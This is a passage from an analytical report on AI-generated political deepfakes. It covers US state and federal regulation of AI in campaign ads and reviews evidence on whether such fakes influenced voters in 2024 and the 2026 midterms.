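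Two other rulings suggest that an appeal might not be easy for Minnesota. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted a conservative group from a separate state law on election misinformation (Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026)). In October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the state's ban on AI-made fake nudes (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

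### Why no federal rule followed

Congress came closest to setting rules for AI in political ads in May 2024, when the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates, with exceptions for news and satire. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Lisa Murkowski had introduced in March, would have required clear labels on certain political ads made or substantially altered with AI. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act called for voluntary guidelines for election offices.

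No one on the committee opposed the guidelines. Deb Fischer, its senior Republican, objected that the other two bills were too broad and would regulate political speech that federal law had not regulated. None of the three passed the full Senate, and all expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had worked on AI legislation, had expected them to fail. "Congress is pathetic," he told Swenson and colleagues a month after the committee votes.

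Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to clarify that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns covers deepfakes. That ban applies to candidates who falsely present themselves as speaking for an opponent in a damaging way. The commissioners first deadlocked on the petition, then voted unanimously in August 2023 to invite public comments (Inside Political Law, 2024). In September 2024 they declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

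That was less than Public Citizen wanted. The interpretation fits a fake message presented as coming from an opponent, but much less clearly fits an attack ad that openly names its sponsor and shows the opponent saying invented words.

In May 2024, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel announced a proposal to require disclosure of AI-generated content in candidate and issue ads, without banning it (FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024)). The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines that July to seek comment on the proposal. Stations would have had to ask every buyer of political airtime whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, disclose it on air and in their public files. Cable and satellite companies would have had similar duties for programming they originated.

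Both Republican FCC commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, dissented. Carr argued that the agency lacked the authority, that it was changing the rules too close to an election, and that viewers would see labels on some screens but not others. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, had already told Rosenworcel in a letter that only the FEC could regulate the subject. Three months after the letter, the FEC decided not to write a rule.

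The law firm Pillsbury, which advises broadcasters, raised practical objections to the proposal. The rule would have covered any use of AI, even software that adjusted a picture's contrast, while most state laws cover only deceptive content. Advertisers could have avoided the label by moving online, where the FCC has no power over ads. Viewers used to seeing labels on television might then have trusted unlabeled ads on social media more. R Street makes the same objection to state labels. The worry is plausible, but neither Pillsbury nor R Street offers evidence that viewers react this way.

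The FCC did not finish the rule before the 2024 election. Carr became chair in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

### The same ad in three states

Suppose a candidate for Congress releases an unlabeled ad three weeks before the general election. In it, an AI-made version of the opponent promises to close the local hospital, a promise the real opponent never made.

In Oregon, the campaign has broken the disclosure law whether the ad runs on television or online, and it risks a fine. A proper label would make the ad legal, even though the promise would still be false.

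In Minnesota, the campaign may have committed a crime whether the ad ran on television or online, because absentee voting has begun and the ad is meant to hurt the opponent. The television station is probably safe, because federal law forbids stations from censoring candidates' own ads and a station that merely sells airtime lacks the intent that Minnesota requires. An online platform is probably safe too, as Provinzino's ruling on X suggests. A supporter who reposts the ad, knowing it is fake and wanting to damage the opponent, faces a greater legal risk.

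A label does not automatically protect an ad in Minnesota. But Colloton's reasoning about parody suggests that an ad is no longer a deepfake under the law if its label is clear enough that no reasonable viewer would believe the clip. In practice, the prohibition may work rather like a strict disclosure rule.

In a state with neither kind of law, the campaign needs no AI label anywhere. The opponent can sue for defamation or complain to the FEC, but neither is likely to produce a result within three weeks. The FCC's proposal would have required a label on the television version in all three states, but not on the online version.

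### The position in late 2026

AI-made attack ads were common in the 2026 midterms, and the rules for them still varied by state. Before the vote, House Democrats said they planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the chamber, Axios reported.

Some federal officials want to limit states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the idea. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since backed Musk's AI company against Minnesota's ban on fake nudes, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). But satirists and platforms, rather than the federal government, have so far led the challenges to state election deepfake laws.

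## Whether deepfakes threatened elections as feared

The warning that deepfakes threaten elections can mean that there will be many deepfakes, that voters will believe them, that the fakes will change how or whether people vote, or that people will stop trusting genuine recordings. Evidence on one of these points often settles little about the others. A campaign can publish hundreds of fakes without fooling anyone, and even people who are fooled may not change their votes if they already disliked the candidate.

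The evidence from 2024 mostly contradicts the warnings about deepfakes. There were more fakes in the 2026 midterms, but so far there is little evidence that they changed votes.

### Counting fakes in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They reported the results in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each case, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

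They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One was a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception worldwide. The essay's title is a little misleading because the database also includes chatbots that answered election questions wrongly but didn't imitate anyone.

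For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

Many people who wanted to mislead voters used cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by selective editing or a false caption. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which collected misinformation about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

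These ratios are better evidence than the raw counts, which are surely too low. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, a Brookings piece by researchers who kept their own database, reports that theirs and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary users found just under 500, going back to 2017, and the Brookings piece describes even that as far from representative. Trackers that miss deepfakes presumably miss cheap fakes too, so the undercount may not change the ratios much. But the most convincing deepfakes are the most likely to escape notice, which could skew the ratios.

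### Why a fake may not change a vote

Simon and Altay think it very unlikely that each deepfake moved thousands of votes, which would make even a low count worrying. A fake has to reach people, hold their attention and then persuade them, and Simon and Altay expect most to fail before the last step. Generative AI makes content cheaper to produce, but voters in a national campaign already see more messages than they can take in. It also can't supply a trusted source. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC carries more weight than a polished clip from a stranger. And people who want misinformation already have plenty, much of it crude, because it only needs to fit what they believe.

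Simon and Altay's evidence on persuasion comes from large studies of ordinary campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments, added nine of their own, and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on whom Americans choose in general elections. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found small effects on turnout.

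These are strong studies, but none of them tested a deepfake, and they concern general elections, in which party loyalty decides most votes. The fake Biden robocall went out before a primary, where every candidate belonged to the same party, and it gave Democrats a false reason to stay home rather than trying to change their minds about a candidate. A lie about how voting works can succeed without overcoming anyone's loyalties, so the research supports much more confidence about fakes that attack a well-known candidate than about fakes that mislead people on when or whether to vote.

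Simon and Altay's evidence is also relevant to the August 2023 test in which ChatGPT was asked to write appeals to particular groups of voters. They cite Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who found that political messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made no statistically detectable difference. A campaign that broke OpenAI's rule on demographic targeting may therefore have gained little from the targeting, though it would still have saved money on copywriters.

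### Why the coverage was alarmed

Simon and Altay see the 2024 predictions as part of a "cycle of technology panics," the psychologist Amy Orben's idea that institutions overreact to a new technology, learn little from it, and start again with the next one. They say the cycle continues partly because some people assume that technology determines what happens in society. Companies, academics and other experts can also gain from making AI sound powerful, politicians can exploit the fear, and news outlets compete for attention. Simon and Altay acknowledge that some of the worry is sincere, and mention a well-documented tendency to think that other people are more easily fooled than oneself.

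To support their argument, Kapoor and Narayanan note that people predicted waves of AI misinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. They also cite a 1912 bill in Congress, written after photo retouching had caused similar worries, that would have made it a crime to edit someone's photograph without consent. The bill died in the Senate.

This explains how a false alarm could spread, but a justified alarm could spread the same way, since news outlets also compete for attention when they are right. The explanation is also about coverage in general, so it can't show why Verma and Zakrzewski, or any other reporters, wrote what they did. Simon and Altay have better support in the timing of their forecast, because Simon and colleagues published their doubts in 2023, before the elections that could have proved them wrong.

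### What 2024 left open

Later reviews broadly agreed with the skeptics. The Social Science Research Council concluded that many predicted threats did not appear in large volumes and that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections, though it considered the risks real. The claim about outcomes is plausible for the presidential race, but nobody measured it directly. To determine whether a deepfake changed a result, a researcher would need to know who saw it and what those people would otherwise have done. In a local race with little news coverage, there may be no record that the fake existed.

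Counting deceptive fakes can also miss the most effective uses of AI. Michigan Public reported that Indonesia's Golkar party published an AI video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Few voters probably thought he was alive. Suharto's son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar supported, then won the presidency after a campaign that also used AI-made cartoon avatars to soften his image. He had many other advantages, so his victory doesn't show that the videos helped him, but if they did, it was without deceiving anyone about who made them or how.

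The calm of 2024 may also have depended on restraint by campaigns, which could disappear. A Center for Democracy and Technology study published in November 2025 found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported signs that this was changing by the following summer. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the center, thought the Trump administration's constant use of AI images had helped make the practice normal.

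### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made ads in May 2026, with about $20 million in spending. By early September it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). In mid-October the totals were 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

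That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, so almost any real use of AI in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI-made ads therefore accounted for less than 3 percent of that spending.

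The Wesleyan figures include ads with any AI-made visuals that the researchers could confirm, whether or not a real person appeared in them, so they are not a count of deepfakes. The researchers looked for news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and had staff flag suspicious footage. They stress that the result is an undercount. In September, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer. The true share was probably higher, since ads with disclaimers are much easier to find.

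Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count, and Deck put the share at 90 percent after the election. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of their main targets. In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity published six AI ads mocking him. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. The ads appeared on screens about 1.4 million times on Facebook, a count that can include the same person more than once. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not apply.

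Hardly anyone could have thought Talarico had performed the song, but the ad could easily have misled viewers about his position, because he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another of the ads showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had called for a "giant welcome mat" with "a lock on the door," but the ad left out the lock. His critics had often cut the quotation in the same way, which doesn't require AI.

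An earlier ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is a harder case. It showed an AI-made Talarico reading posts he had written on X. A committee spokeswoman told Reuters (2026) that Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words." Talarico wrote the words, but nobody had heard him say them, and the committee's software generated his tone and expression. His campaign complained that his opponents were using deepfakes to mislead voters. Quoting the posts on screen would have informed viewers just as well, so the committee presumably thought the fake performance added something.

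Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad can keep its emotional effect even on voters who recognize it as synthetic. If so, asking whether people were fooled is too narrow a test of deepfakes' effect on elections, and the labels that disclosure laws require would do less good than intended.

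These ads also cast some doubt on Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates. A few hundred dollars would have paid for a slowed-down speech, but not for a lifelike fake of a future senator in a musical number. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods once required "a full movie studio." Simon and Altay had conceded that cheap, quick tools might lead propagandists to replace some crude fakes with polished ones, but they left open whether the polished ones would persuade anyone.

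### Whether the 2026 ads worked

Talarico won. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot and that their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

Republicans made about nine in ten of the AI ads, so they should have done better if such ads were very powerful. That is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions. But election results alone can't rule out smaller effects, since Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, or by less if they had spent the money on ordinary ones.

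The strategists may also do better next time. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reported that the data that AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim later ads at very specific audiences. Research on tailored messages gives some reason to doubt that such targeting will help much, though it tested text, not video.

### Chatbots that argue

Simon and Altay have doubts about political ads, but they accept that a chatbot can change minds in conversation. They cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that it eased worries about the HPV vaccine. The chatbot in the conspiracy study did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra program. Chatbots may therefore be more persuasive when the evidence supports their claims, though they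 can also cherry-pick facts to support a dubious one.

Simon and Altay doubt that a campaign could easily repeat such results. Researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots, and voters at home might not bother. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, concluded that AI can persuade each person as well as a human can when people have to pay attention. Otherwise, the cost of reaching people and the size of the audience limit its effect, and Chen and colleagues judged traditional campaign methods much easier to use on a large scale.

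The results don't apply directly to fake videos either. A chatbot can ask what someone thinks and respond to that person's objections, and early research suggests that facts and well-aimed counterarguments account for much of the persuasion. A deepfake shows everyone the same invented event and can't answer a viewer's doubts. But a short video can reach people who never chose to watch it, while few voters seek out an argument with a campaign's chatbot.

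### Doubt about what is real

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains when the existence of fakes makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a candidate caught on tape taking a bribe could claim that AI made the tape, and voters who know that deepfakes exist might believe it.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that this worries him more than AI fooling people. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise skeptical, also count it among the real dangers. An analysis that Simon and Altay themselves cite, covering studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, gives the worry some support. It found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news, which makes them harder to fool with a deepfake but easier to convince that a genuine recording is fake.

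There is little direct evidence of harm. In a Marist poll from March 2026, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The poll did not measure whether people had rejected anything true. Simon and Altay suggest that alarming predictions could reduce trust in democracy, which would make some of the warnings partly self-fulfilling.

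Missing disclaimers on AI-made ads in 2026 could make the problem worse. Most of the ads that researchers identified had no label, so voters have no good reason to assume an unlabeled video is genuine. A politician who wants to deny a real video can point that out.
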